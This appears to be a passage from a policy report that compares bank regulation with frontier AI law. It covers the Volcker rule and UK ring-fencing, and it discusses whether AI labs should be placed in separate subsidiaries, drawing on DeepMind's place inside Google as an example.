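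Other banks appear to have moved assets into branches. Between the end of 2015 and September 2017, banks that had to create a new holding company increased their American branch assets by 16 percent, compared with 6 percent for banks that already had one. If the first group's branch assets had grown at the same rate as the second's, they would have been $58 billion lower. The new holding companies shrank by about $100 billion, or 10 percent of their assets, in the year to September 2017, while the older ones stayed the same size. Data on lending across borders suggest that some assets went to offices abroad.

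Paligorova and Temesvary (2021), in *Foreign banks' asset reallocation*, tested this with reports that 14 foreign banks filed with the Fed between late 2014 and early 2018. They compared banks that had to reorganise with banks that already had a compliant holding company, before and after the end of 2015, when the banks knew what structure they would need. The affected banks' branch assets rose by about 27 percent relative to the others, and their assets subject to the new rule fell by about 20 percent. With so few banks the exact figures are uncertain, and the second estimate is weaker. The comparison group also did more ordinary banking than the affected banks, a problem BIS notes in its own similar comparison. But both studies find movement in the same direction, and Paligorova and Temesvary say much of it came from dealing in government securities and short-term lending against securities.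 These assets are easier to rebook in another office than loans to a network of borrowers.

The banks started adjusting before the rule took effect, so a regulator that compared their size just before and just after July 2016 would have missed much of the response.

### Trading for the bank's own account

The Volcker rule, also part of Dodd-Frank, bans banks from trading for their own profit and limits their investments in hedge funds and private equity. It still lets them trade for customers, hold securities that customers are likely to want and hedge, which means taking a position that would gain if another one lost. (Britain chose instead to ring-fence retail banks from trading.)

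The Volcker rule can allow or ban the same purchase, depending on why the bank makes it. Suppose a bank buys $50 million of a company's bonds. This is allowed if the bank expects to sell them to customers soon, and banned if it is betting that the price will rise. If the bank has bet against similar bonds elsewhere, the purchase may be a permitted hedge. The trade record alone doesn't show which it was, so an examiner has to look at the bank's positions, its customers and how it pays its traders.

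*Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions* (Keppo and Korte, 2018) compares American bank holding companies around the announcement of the Volcker Rule. Banks affected by the rule reduced their trading books, the assets they hold for trading, relative to total assets by 2.34 percent more than other banks did. Hedge funds, which the ban didn't cover, grew in the same period. The affected banks' overall risk did not fall relative to other banks, because the returns on their assets became riskier.

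Keppo and Korte also looked for signs that the remaining trading was hedging. If it was, trading profits should have tended to rise when the rest of the bank did badly. In an earlier version of the study, summarised in VoxEU's *Full compliance*, trading returns and the banks' other returns instead moved together more closely at the most affected banks after Congress passed the rule. Those banks seemed to be hedging less, although the rule explicitly allowed hedging.

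The study covers the early response, when regulators had only recently finished the detailed rules and banks didn't yet have to comply fully. Later evidence is more favourable. *Banks as Regulated Traders* (Falato, Iercosan and Zikes, 2021) uses regulators' data on banks' weekly trading profits to estimate how strongly those profits responded to changes in markets. It finds that banks had large trading exposures to the stock market before the rule and cut them afterwards. Both findings can be right, since the first concerns a bank's total risk and the second a particular risk in its trading. The rule probably changed what banks traded, but there is less reason to think that it made them safer overall.

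### AI triggers with the same weaknesses

The state AI laws and the FRONTIER Act avoid the section 20 problem because none of them uses a ratio to decide who is covered. A conglomerate that adds advertising revenue to its AI revenue only moves further above a fixed dollar threshold. Ball's draft statute is more vulnerable because it counts costs "predominantly attributable" to frontier research, which works like a 50 percent test for each cost. If a group has two $6 billion data centres and uses 60 percent of one and none of the other for frontier research, the draft would count $6 billion. If the group spread the same research evenly, using 30 percent of each, the draft would count nothing.

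The European Commission also uses a ratio to test companies that modify someone else's model. The test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A sister company can't lower this ratio by running other work on the same chips, because the original training compute doesn't change. Legislators who need a ratio could look for a denominator like this, which the company can't enlarge later.

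Fixed dollar thresholds are still sensitive to prices, as the section 20 cap was. If chips became cheaper, a group could do the same research for less money and fall below the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold, much as changes in interest rates moved affiliates closer to or further from the cap.

The nonbank banks are a closer parallel for current AI law. A company must meet two tests to fall in the top tier of the state laws, and three to fall in the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers. Each added test spares some companies that legislators didn't want to burden, as the 1966 and 1970 amendments did, but gives others another way to avoid the law. A conglomerate can't avoid meeting the state laws' revenue test, because its affiliates' sales count. The federal bill's spending test is easier to avoid, because the bill doesn't settle how to divide the cost of a shared data centre. Casper and colleagues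 recommend separate triggers, any one of which would be enough to cover a company, like the revenue or asset test for financial companies. This would remove most of the incentive to avoid a single test, but it would also cover more companies that pose little risk.

Europe's definition of a provider also has two parts, and a company that uses its model only internally arguably does not meet the second, which is placing the model on the market.

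Under the federal bill, the Under Secretary couldn't lower the thresholds or clearly define an affiliate, and so would have even less room to fix a definition than the Fed had in *Dimension*. A general clause against evasion wouldn't solve this if courts read it as they read the Fed's. Congress would have to say that the regulator may treat a company as covered when it has arranged its business to fall outside the definition.

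Congress could also copy the 1987 repair and define covered companies by something they don't want to give up. Training compute partly meets this test, since a developer that stays well below 10^26 operations may end up with a weaker model. But it's less reliable than deposit insurance, because better training methods reduce how much capability a developer loses by using less compute. Keppo and Korte's result suggests that a developer could also cut training compute and make up for it elsewhere, for example by giving a smaller model more time to work on each question.

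Several AI provisions depend on purpose, as the Volcker rule does. They include Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition of covered research, the EU's exemption for scientific research, and the American definitions of deployment, which exclude access given mainly for evaluation. Under the American definitions, a group could give an unreleased model to thousands of its cloud customers' engineers and call this an evaluation.

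Intent is easier to judge under California's and New York's "intends to use" wording, because reserving chips for a large run leaves a record. For evaluation, legislators could add a limit that doesn't depend on purpose, such as treating access by more than 500 outsiders as deployment. A company could still avoid the limit by giving access to 499, but a regulator could check the number.

Some AI rules also share the weakness that let Taunus escape: everything depended on where one small company sat in the group. If only the company that trained a model counts as its developer, the duties stay with that company even when the model and most of the business move elsewhere. Read literally, the FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate adds a gap like the one for foreign banks' branches, because a group could move AI spending to a sister company that doesn't count as an affiliate.

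## What did ring-fencing require of British banks, and what did it change?

American legislators had trouble deciding which companies were banks, but after the 2008 financial crisis the British government already knew which groups worried it. It wanted to separate each group's retail bank from its investment bank. It had rescued all of Royal Bank of Scotland, including the investment bank, because it couldn't let the part that held people's savings fail.

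The Independent Commission on Banking, led by the economist John Vickers, proposed ring-fencing in September 2011, and Parliament made it law in December 2013. From January 1, 2019, each large banking group had to hold its British retail business in a separate subsidiary, the ring-fenced bank. The group could keep its investment bank, but only in a different subsidiary.

### What goes on each side of the fence

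The law sorts banking into three categories, which Bank of England economists Chavaz and Elliott (2021) describe in *Separating Retail and Investment Banking*.

| Where the activity may sit | Main examples |
| --- | --- |
| Only in the ring-fenced bank | Deposits, payments and overdrafts for individuals and small businesses |
| On either side | Mortgages, loans to larger companies |
| Only outside the ring-fenced bank | Trading for the bank's own profit, underwriting securities, most lending to other financial firms, operations outside the European Economic Area |

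The groups had some choice over the middle category. All of them put their mortgages inside the fence, but they generally put syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one large company, outside it.

The ring-fenced bank must also be able to survive without the rest of its group. It needs independent governance, and it must meet requirements for capital and liquidity (cash and assets it can sell quickly) by itself. If it lends to its sister investment bank, it must do so at arm's length and hold capital against the loan. The price of such a loan is easier to check than the price of unique technology, because banks borrow from outsiders every day.

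Operations have to be separate too. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026), the government's latest review of the regime, describes a bar on sharing services and operational resources between the ring-fenced bank and the investment bank, so that the first can keep working if the second collapses. The ring-fenced bank can still buy services from outside firms, or from a group company that supplies both banks but runs neither. It cannot become liable for the pensions of the rest of the group.

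### The £25 billion threshold

The law originally applied to groups with more than £25 billion of retail deposits. Building societies, which their members own, were exempt. Five groups had to reorganise: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Santander UK and Royal Bank of Scotland (now NatWest).

Goldman Sachs stayed outside the ring-fencing regime. In June 2020, it stopped opening new accounts at Marcus, its British online savings business, after a rush of deposits during the first Covid lockdown brought it near the threshold. The timing suggests that Goldman wanted to avoid ring-fencing, which would have stopped it from using those savings to fund investment banking. But a bank that pays savers a high rate may also turn deposits away because it can't use them profitably.

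It would be hard to find out whether other banks held back. Economists could detect Chinese firms crowding around a tax threshold because there were so many of them. Britain has few large banks, and Chavaz and Elliott note that the banks' sizes don't allow a sharp comparison of those just above £25 billion with those just below.

A fixed threshold also tightens as deposits grow. If all deposits grew by 5 percent a year, a bank with £25 billion in January 2019 would have had about £33.5 billion by January 2025 without gaining market share. An independent panel under Keith Skeoch, a former chief executive of the investment company abrdn, nevertheless recommended keeping the £25 billion figure in 2022, according to FIN's *HM Treasury publishes ringfencing Review*. The government raised it to £35 billion in February 2025 and has promised to review it every three years, starting in 2028.

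The government did adopt another of the panel's ideas, releasing banks that do little investment banking. A group with more than £35 billion of retail deposits can now avoid ring-fencing if its trading assets are less than 10 percent of its tier 1 capital, the kind that absorbs losses first. The exemption excludes banks in the global groups that international regulators consider most dangerous to the financial system. Goldman is one of those groups, so it couldn't qualify even if its British bank did no trading. The same five groups were still subject to ring-fencing in May 2026.

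### What happened to lending

Banks generally pay less for retail deposits than for wholesale funding, the money they borrow from investors and other institutions. Ring-fencing therefore affected the price of loans as well as the safety of savings. Chavaz and Elliott illustrate this with an imaginary bank that has £80 billion of mortgages and £20 billion of investment banking assets, funded by £60 billion of deposits and £40 billion of wholesale money. Before separation, deposits fund 60 percent of all its assets. Afterwards, they fund 75 percent of the mortgages and none of the investment bank.

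At the five real groups, the deposit share rose by an average of 18 percentage points inside the ring-fence and fell by 45 points outside it. The effect varied widely between groups, because a bank that did little besides retail lending hardly had to change.

Chavaz and Elliott used that variation, along with the dates and lengths of the loans, to measure how separation affected lending. Banks knew from late 2013 that ring-fencing was coming. A one-year loan made in January 2017 would be repaid before it took effect, while a five-year loan made that day would have 60 percent of its term under the new rules. If cheaper funding was the cause, the same bank should have cut its rate more on the longer loan. Comparing loans made by one bank in the same month also removes the effect of events such as the Brexit referendum, unless those events changed rates on long and short loans in the same pattern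 as ring-fencing would.

The data covered more than four million British fixed-rate mortgages made between 2010 and mid-2019. Where ring-fencing raised a bank's deposit share by 22 percentage points, its mortgage rates were about 0.2 percentage points lower, a saving of roughly £280 a year on the average loan of £140,000. Its share of the market for that type of mortgage rose by 3.3 percentage points. The rate cuts were no larger on mortgages with small down payments, so the ring-fenced banks don't seem to have sought riskier borrowers.

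Large companies got less credit under ring-fencing. Economists studying syndicated loans worldwide found that a fall of 11 percentage points in the deposit share was associated with a 6 percent drop in the size of loans and a 15 percent drop in their number. Banks cut back more on foreign borrowers than on British ones.

Ring-fencing also affected smaller lenders, which the law didn't cover. The five groups already made about two-thirds of British mortgages, and the market became slightly more concentrated in the areas where they were strongest, by about 3 percent of a standard deviation for a typical difference in exposure. Smaller banks facing more of this competition cut their rates most on mortgages with small down payments, and made more of them. Some risk therefore moved from the regulated groups to lenders outside the regime, much as Goodhart's boundary argument would predict, although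 here the cause was competition from cheaper mortgages, not customers leaving to avoid a rule.

The study's estimates rest on only five affected groups, but its design is about as good as that number allows. The version published in 2026, Chavaz and Elliott's *Side effects of separating retail and investment banking*, reaches the same main conclusions. Chavaz and Elliott add that the shift towards the biggest lenders casts doubt on whether separation makes those banks less important to the financial system.

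### Whether the fence made banks safer

None of the five groups has failed since 2019, so ring-fencing has not been tested in the situation Parliament designed it for. The next best evidence is the interest rates professional lenders charge. *The ring-fencing bonus* (Erten, Neamțu and Thanassoulis, 2026) studies the market in which banks borrow cash, usually overnight, against British government bonds. The bonds make the loans nearly safe, so a difference in rates between two borrowers on the same day mostly reflects how much lenders trust each of them.

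Ring-fenced groups borrowed at rates 3.5 percent below the median, and ring-fenced subsidiaries at rates about 10 percent below it. These are percentages of the rate, not percentage points, so if the median rate were 0.5 percent, a ring-fenced subsidiary would pay about 0.45 percent. The difference is small on one loan, but it widened in times of stress such as the Covid pandemic. Rates for the banks outside the fence hardly changed, although losing their claim on the group's deposits might have been expected to worry lenders.

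HSBC and Barclays set up their ring-fenced subsidiaries in 2018, but lenders gave them no discount until the law took effect in January 2019, according to Warwick Business School's *Ringing the changes*, an article based on the study. The groups were organised the same way in both years, but the law now stopped them from draining the retail bank's cash below the required level in an emergency. Lenders evidently hadn't believed that they would refrain from this voluntarily. A company that puts a risky activity in a separate subsidiary and promises to respect the boundary would probably face similar doubts.

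### The cost, and who wants the regime gone

The Vickers commission estimated that its reforms would cost the industry about £4 billion to £7 billion, Retail Banker International reported in 2011. That estimate also covers higher equity requirements for retail banks, so it doesn't show how much ring-fencing alone would cost.

Customers bear some of the cost of ring-fencing. HM Treasury estimates that retail deposits were around 0.7 percentage points cheaper than wholesale funding between 2010 and 2019. A growing company that needs a product the ring-fenced bank can't sell may have to move to the investment bank, which can't use those deposits to fund its loans. On a £10 million loan, the company would pay £70,000 more a year if the bank passed on the full difference.

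The law required an official review after two years, which Skeoch's panel carried out. In a preliminary finding in January 2022, the panel called the regime "overly rigid" but saw no distortion of competition in retail banking (*U.K. Bank Ring-Fencing Regime Is 'Overly Rigid,' Review Says*, Bloomberg Law, 2022). This is in tension with Chavaz and Elliott's finding on mortgages, though a small increase in concentration need not amount to a distortion. In its final report, the RFPT Independent Review (2022), the panel credited ring-fencing with helping make British retail banking more resilient and wanted to keep it for the time being. According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, the panel expected the benefits to shrink as Britain developed its resolution regime for failing banks, under which shareholders and creditors bear the losses while the authorities keep essential services running. It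 wanted the authorities to have the power to release from ring-fencing any bank they judged they could deal with in that way.

Some banks have pressed the government to go further and scrap ring-fencing. Their best argument is that resolution now provides the same protection, so they are paying for it twice. Erten and Thanassoulis reply in the Warwick article that Switzerland considered making creditors bear the losses when Credit Suisse failed in 2023 but decided against it. One case doesn't prove that resolution would fail in Britain, but it weakens the argument for relying on resolution alone.

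The Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, decided in 2025 to reform ring-fencing rather than abolish it, and the Treasury published the result in May 2026. Some banks had asked for more freedom to move deposits across the ring-fence, so that a ring-fenced bank could lend to its sister investment bank without holding capital against the loan. They argued that rivals below the threshold could use their deposits as they liked, that some ring-fenced banks had more cash than they could use, and that investment banks would benefit from that cash when markets were volatile. Banks disagreed about the proposal, and some feared it would damage depositors' confidence. The government refused because the change would have made the two sides depend on each other for money.

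The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, proposed in July to delete its ring-fencing rules on shared services, such as staff and machines. It thinks newer rules on keeping services running in a crisis may give enough protection. Erten and Thanassoulis object that shared operations would make a troubled group harder to split up. The PRA knows these banks far better than outsiders do, but its confidence depends on plans that no big British bank has yet had to use in a failure.

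The largest change is a "growth allowance", which would let ring-fenced banks do some business that the law now forbids. HM Treasury gives the details in a July consultation, *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026), which has the same title as the May review. The allowance would be limited to 10 percent of a bank's credit-risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. The government thinks this could release up to £80 billion of finance for British businesses and infrastructure.

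A limit of this kind has the same weakness as the old American cap on securities affiliates, because a group can raise it by moving permitted business into the bank. The total includes the new business itself, so a bank with £90 billion of ordinary risk-weighted assets could add £10 billion of otherwise forbidden ones. Corporate loans can sit on either side of the ring-fence, so if the group then moved £9 billion of risk-weighted corporate loans into the ring-fenced bank, the bank could add another £1 billion of forbidden assets. The Treasury plans to average the figures over 36 months, which would slow this manoeuvre but not prevent it.

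The government also wants to move much of the detail from statute into PRA rules, with Parliament's approval. The main aim is to loosen rules more quickly, but the PRA could presumably also tighten a rule that banks had found a way around. The US Federal Reserve lacked that freedom in 1986, when the Supreme Court struck down its new definition of a bank.

The consultation closed on September 8, and the government expects to put the final order before Parliament in 2027, once a wider financial services bill has passed. Norman (2026), in *Reeves to make next steps on ring-fencing at Mansion House*, expected a new Chancellor to respond to the results instead of Reeves.

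### Deposits, weights, training runs and chips

Ring-fencing has been workable partly because retail deposits are easy to count. Each has a balance, a named customer and a single bank that owes the money, and banks would keep these records even without ring-fencing. It also helps that Parliament wanted to protect the deposits themselves, so officials didn't have to rely on a proxy.

The other parts of the ring-fence have needed more revision. To define what a ring-fenced bank may not do, the government had to list the permitted derivatives by type and length, and the kinds of financial firm to which the bank may not lend. It has been amending those lists ever since. In July it considered exempting firms that deal only on behalf of clients, but gave up the idea because many of them briefly trade for themselves while carrying out a client's order. Even banking regulators struggle to apply a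 boundary that depends on what a business does rather than what it holds.

Frontier AI has no exact equivalent of a deposit. The closest thing for a safety law to protect is a model's weights. A company can list every copy, who controls it, and who has access to it. But copying weights costs almost nothing, and the laboratory still has them after Search gets a copy. Sister companies also fine-tune models, and after enough changes, whether two files are the same model is a matter of judgment.

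The operations in a training run can be counted, apart from a few that are disputed, but a run works better as a legal trigger than as something to fence. Once it ends, only the weights remain to be held in one subsidiary.

Chips come closest to deposits in one respect, because an hour a chip spends training a model can't also be spent on advertisements. Each chip also has an owner and a location, but the owner may not be the user. SpaceX, for example, rents the Colossus machines to Anthropic. A regulator would therefore have to count chip-hours by user. A bank's deposit total is the amount savers could lose, but a regulator could not tell from even an exact count of chip-hours how dangerous the resulting model was.

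## Should frontier AI be held in a separate company?

British banking groups could keep their investment banks, but only in separate subsidiaries from their retail banks. The state AI laws and the FRONTIER Act let a group choose where to put its AI work. Legislators who wanted to change that could draw on a debate among financial regulators about technology companies that had begun offering payments, loans and insurance.

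### Ban, segregate or regulate the group

*Big tech regulation* (Ehrentraud, Lloyd Evans and colleagues, 2022) sets out three approaches to regulating large technology companies. Restriction bars a group from combining the regulated activity with its other businesses. Segregation lets the group keep both, but it must put the regulated activity under a separate holding company that has limited dealings with the rest of the group. Inclusion leaves the businesses together and makes the parent responsible for the whole group.

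American banking law mostly follows the restriction approach, since it keeps banks out of most commercial business. A company that owns a bank can still buy up to 5 percent of the voting shares of a commercial company, such as a carmaker, if it doesn't control that company. If Congress copied this rule for frontier AI, Microsoft would probably have to sell most of its stake in OpenAI, while Google could keep a nonvoting stake in Anthropic. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX would also have to sell or close their own model businesses. If they closed them, the United States would have few frontier developers left. Ehrentraud and colleagues rejected restriction for finance as too intrusive, because customers would lose useful technology and have fewer providers to choose from.

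Segregation can be mild or strict. At its strictest, the separate company has its own governance and can't share data or technology with its sister companies. This is fairly simple to supervise, because officials can concentrate on one part of the group. But technology companies do well in finance because they can reuse the data and systems they already have, so Ehrentraud and colleagues think strict segregation there could have the same effect as a ban. They also doubt that the separation would hold in a crisis.

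Under inclusion, the parent's duties would cover the choice of directors, conflicts of interest, data handling and keeping services running. The group might still have to put its financial businesses under one holding company, so that officials could see dealings between them and the rest of the group. Under Ehrentraud and colleagues' approach, officials would generally not supervise the group's other subsidiaries directly, except those that supply critical technology, such as cloud providers. The 2023 BIS speech *Big techs in finance* suggested that combining segregation and inclusion may work best.

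### Holding companies in American and Chinese law

In 1995 a committee of bank, securities and insurance regulators considered conglomerates that were mainly industrial or commercial but also owned a financial company. The regulators couldn't judge whether such a group had enough capital, because rules written for banks don't suit industrial or commercial businesses. They suggested putting the financial companies under an intermediate holding company, but gave these groups little attention afterward. Ehrentraud and colleagues explain that most of the groups were industrial companies that could not expand quickly, and that the large technology groups came later.

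Section 167 of the Dodd-Frank Act uses a similar structure for large nonbank financial companies that the Fed supervises. If such a company also has other kinds of business, the Fed can order it to move its financial activities into an intermediate holding company, normally within 90 days. The Fed must give that order if the separation is necessary to supervise the financial activities properly or to keep its supervision from extending to the commercial ones. The group doesn't have to sell its commercial businesses.

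Technology groups would like that limit, because an AI regulator could inspect the company that trains Gemini without gaining any power over YouTube's dealings with musicians. A related section of the U.S. Code lets the Fed supervise an intermediate holding company directly.

Section 167's exemption for internal activities would be a bad model for AI. It lets a company keep "internal financial activities", such as managing its own cash, outside the holding company. This includes an internal activity that the company also performed for outsiders before the law passed, if at least two-thirds of the assets or revenue come from the group itself. A similar exemption for AI would cover internal use, and could cover a laboratory that works mostly for its sister companies, as laboratories inside conglomerates usually do.

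China has gone further by requiring anyone who controls two or more kinds of financial institution above certain sizes to get a financial holding company licence, under rules that took effect in November 2020, according to Freshfields' *Financial Holding Companies Are Now Regulated in China* (2020). The rules define control, which the state AI laws leave undefined, to include a majority of the votes or the practical ability to direct the board or the institution's activities. The holding company may only invest in and manage its subsidiaries. New groups can have no more than three tiers of ownership, and the subsidiaries can't own shares in one another. A senior manager of one subsidiary can't be a senior manager of another.

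These rules would miss the most important dealings in an AI group. Ehrentraud and colleagues point out that the detailed provisions on sharing data and systems apply only within the financial part of the group. A bank and an insurer under the same holding company must specify who is responsible when they share customer records. When the bank deals with the group's online shop, only a general duty to follow market principles applies. An AI law with the same gap would regulate the exchange of model weights between two laboratories, but not a laboratory's transfer of weights to Search.

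There is also little evidence about how the Chinese rules work for technology companies. Ehrentraud and colleagues expected Tencent and Ant Group, the payments company linked to Alibaba, to apply for licences. But the digest accompanying Caixin's *China Orders 205 Firms to Drop ‘Financial Holding’ From Names* (2026) reports only three approved groups, all state-owned. CTILS's *Revised Administrative Measures for the Licensing of Banking and Insurance Institutions* gives the same three, CITIC, Beijing Financial Holdings and China Merchants, as examples.

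### What an AI subsidiary could look like

Suppose Congress ordered a conglomerate with a search engine, a cloud business and a frontier AI laboratory to put the laboratory in its own subsidiary. The order would have to settle at least who holds the model weights, who supplies the computing power, who employs the researchers and what the subsidiary's board can refuse.

The model company should own the weights of every frontier model the group trains, including versions adapted for one product. Search would send questions to the model company's software without receiving a copy of the model. One company could then list everyone with access to the weights and keep a single record of incidents. The servers could stay in the cloud company's buildings, provided that the model company's staff controlled access to them. If Search wanted a version that wrote shorter answers, it would supply examples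 and the model company would do the fine-tuning.

The model company would rent most of its computing power from the cloud company under a written contract. A regulator could check the rent against the price outside customers pay for the same chips. The model company should also be free to rent from other suppliers. Otherwise the parent could stop a training run or a long safety test by telling the cloud company to say it had no chips to spare.

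The people who train, test and secure the models would move to the model company, and the people who build search pages would stay where they are. Engineers who do both would have to choose. The Chinese limit on shared managers would help by preventing the head of Search from also running the model company. Researchers paid in the parent's shares benefit when Search earns more from a model, but shares in the model company would be hard to value, as Alphabet has found with Waymo.

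The model company's board should be able to refuse to train a model, release it or let sister companies use it. The board can't use that power freely if the parent can replace directors at will. The law could require that most directors hold no other position in the group, and that the parent give the regulator its reasons before removing any of them. The parent could still use its control of the budget to pressure the board, since a frontier laboratory can spend billions of dollars before its revenue covers its costs. Funding agreed for three years at a time would give the directors some protection from this.

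Section 167 offers a model for reporting. The Fed can restrict dealings between the holding company and its affiliates, and can require the parent to file reports under oath, but only to check that it is following the section. An AI regulator could ask the parent for a quarterly statement of which sister companies use each model and for what, how many chip-hours they buy, and what they pay. It could also ask for every case in which a sister company overrode a safety setting. These reports would show where the sister companies' use of a model created a risk, without requiring the regulator to supervise those companies.

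### Clearer responsibility and accounts

If the law named the model company as the developer, a corporate group could no longer dispute which subsidiary had trained the model or whether Search was a third party. The model company would also see many incidents in its own logs, so the deadline for reporting them wouldn't depend on when a sister company chose to disclose them. Search would still need its own duties, since it could ignore a warning about a dangerous use.

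Separate accounts would show the group's training costs, at least those the model company paid itself. Ehrentraud and colleagues expect a similar benefit in finance, where critics say technology groups' segment reports can hide subsidies between businesses. The model company's revenue would be much less informative, because most of it would depend on prices set within the group.

Holding frontier AI in a separate company would make it easier to see whether a group favoured its own AI, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to do so. Suppose the group's cloud company charges both its sister AI company and an outside developer $2 an hour for chips that cost $1.20 an hour to supply. Each wants 50 million chip-hours to train a model that would earn $80 million. The outside developer would have to pay $100 million, so it wouldn't train the model. The AI company would pay the same, but $40 million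 of that would be the cloud company's profit. Training would therefore cost the group only $60 million, and the parent would order it.

That advantage exists only if the chips would otherwise be idle. If the cloud company could rent them to someone else for $2 an hour, the parent would give up $100 million by using them and would have no more reason than the outside developer to train the model. When chips are scarce, the greater danger is that the cloud company serves its sister company first. A regulator could detect this from waiting times and refused orders, which would be easier to collect if the two companies had a contract.

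### Proposals to split the ownership

Some competition scholars propose structural separation, which stops one owner from holding both a supplier and a business that competes with that supplier's customers. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI as a stack of layers, such as chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They find concentration within layers, and also across them because the same companies operate in several. They argue that a company that supplies its own competitors has a reason to treat them badly, which separation would remove.

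Later proposals focus on the cloud. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Ramzanali, 2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 29, 20 and 13 percent of cloud revenue. It compares the industry to banking and telecommunications and argues that it needs similar regulation. Another report by Ramzanali, of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, makes structural separation a key remedy for cloud companies' conflicts of interest, according to The American Prospect.

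AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several possible forms of separation. The government could bar cloud companies from the market for general-purpose models or make the largest technology companies sell their cloud businesses. It could also keep model developers out of other AI markets or stop chip designers from investing in AI developers.

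These proposals would divide the industry in different places. If Alphabet had to sell Google Cloud, it could keep Gemini inside Search, Gmail and YouTube, and a safety regulator would have as much trouble as before identifying the developer within the company. Barring model developers from other AI markets would separate Gemini from Search, but it could also force OpenAI to choose between developing models and running ChatGPT, although OpenAI has no large search or advertising business to protect. The proposals would change who profits from a dangerous model, but none would by itself make the model safer.

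### Lost sharing and slower work

The main drawback of separation is that the businesses could share less. Suppose a group has 100,000 chips, and its products use 60,000 in the busiest hour but 35,000 on average. If the businesses share the chips, AI research can use an average of 65,000. If the group must reserve 60,000 for its products, research gets 40,000, and the group would have to buy 25,000 more to make up the difference. The real loss would be smaller, since a large training run can't easily use chips that are free only at night.

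Most of that loss would come from a ban on sharing, which a separate company doesn't need. The model company could rent the cloud company's spare chips by the hour under a contract that specified who had priority. Britain's experience supports separating the companies but letting them share, since bank regulators there are now proposing to drop their ring-fencing rules on shared services. Data would be more of a problem, because a strict wall at SpaceX would cut Grok off from X posts.

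Separate companies can build strong models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, matched or beat American models with a fraction of the resources, according to Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, although DeepSeek's best-known cost figure left out some of the work. These examples don't show that breaking up a conglomerate would be cheap. OpenAI and Anthropic built their organisations around their models, whereas Alphabet would have to take apart arrangements that already work.

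Separation would also slow decisions. A product manager who can now ask a colleague for a new version of Gemini would have to place an order, agree on a price and perhaps get the board's approval. This delay is wasteful for an ordinary improvement to Search, but when the request is for an unreleased model with dangerous abilities, it gives someone time to check the request, which is much of the reason to have a separate company. A good law would therefore let the board approve routine uses in advance and decide individually only on new models and riskier uses.

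### A subsidiary that can't pay for the harm

A shareholder can normally lose only what it has invested in a company. If a poorly funded subsidiary that held the AI models caused an enormous accident, victims could claim its assets but might not be able to claim against the parent. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. It reduces what victims receive and weakens the subsidiary's reason to prevent the accident, because the subsidiary ignores any harm beyond the value of its assets.

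Suppose a safeguard costs $40 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. It is worth buying because it prevents $100 million of expected harm. But if the model company has only $1 billion in assets, it can't lose more than that, so the safeguard saves it only $10 million in expected losses and the company has no financial reason to buy it.

The liability rule affects how much money the company needs before it will buy the safeguard. If the company must pay for any accident it causes, it will buy the safeguard once it has more than $4 billion, because a one-point cut in risk is then worth more than $40 million. If it must pay only when it was careless, and a court would consider it careless to go without the safeguard, $2 billion would be enough, because buying the safeguard would remove its entire 2 percent risk of having to pay. A company could therefore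 have good reason to be careful even if it could not cover the whole loss.

Conglomerates can already put their AI work in a subsidiary, which, like a start-up, may have too little money to compensate victims. A group with a famous brand also has commercial reasons to do so. But a law that only required every group to separate its AI work could protect businesses such as Google's Search and YouTube from claims that can reach them today.

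Capital requirements are one possible remedy. A bank regulator can base them on long records of loan losses, but there is no comparable record of accidents caused by frontier models. The type of asset matters too. The company could sell its chips after an accident, but its model weights might be worthless if the regulator had just withdrawn the model. Cash or government bonds would be safer, but if the group could earn 5 percentage points more by investing the money elsewhere, holding $4 billion in them would cost it $200 million a year. Ehrentraud and colleagues doubt that capital rules would address most of the risks of technology groups in finance, since those risks usually don't come from a shortage of money.

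Insurance could work better if the insurer could inspect the company. Under a policy covering the full $10 billion, the fair premium would be $200 million without the safeguard and $100 million with it, so the company would buy the safeguard. But it wouldn't buy the policy voluntarily, because without insurance it can lose only its $1 billion in assets, for an expected loss of $20 million. The law would have to make insurance compulsory, and insurers would have to be willing to offer that much coverage. With a $500 million policy, buying the safeguard would cut the premium by only $5 million.

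A parent guarantee is the simplest remedy for a rich conglomerate. Section 167 requires a parent to be a "source of strength" for its intermediate holding company, and the Fed can enforce this as if the parent were a bank holding company. China similarly requires a financial holding company to be able to keep supplying capital to its subsidiaries. These duties are meant to keep a financial company solvent, so an AI law should also let victims claim directly from the parent. The parent would then have the full $10 billion at stake and want the model company to buy the safeguard.

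A parent that pays for the model company's mistakes will also want a say in its decisions, which conflicts with giving the company an independent board. The law could settle this by giving both the parent and the board a veto over releases. The parent could block a model it considered too risky to guarantee, and the board could block one the parent wanted to sell.

### DeepMind inside Google

The nearest real case is DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for $600 million. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis spent much of the previous year negotiating the terms, and DeepMind was to operate as a separate entity, according to *DeepMind and Google*. DeepMind also had an ethics board, but declined to reveal who sat on it. DeepMind's executives then spent years seeking more legal autonomy, without success. In April 2023, after ChatGPT put Google under pressure to move faster, Google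 merged DeepMind with its Brain team.

In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman. Google didn't appoint a successor. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind engineers said the laboratory was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving to California and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy over its research.

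Both descriptions could be accurate, since a laboratory can choose its own research while its parent decides how to use the results. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, later asked Pichai to reconsider. Employees of a model company with the powers sketched above could have asked its own directors, who might have approved the deal too. Anthropic, which has no parent, refused similar terms, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

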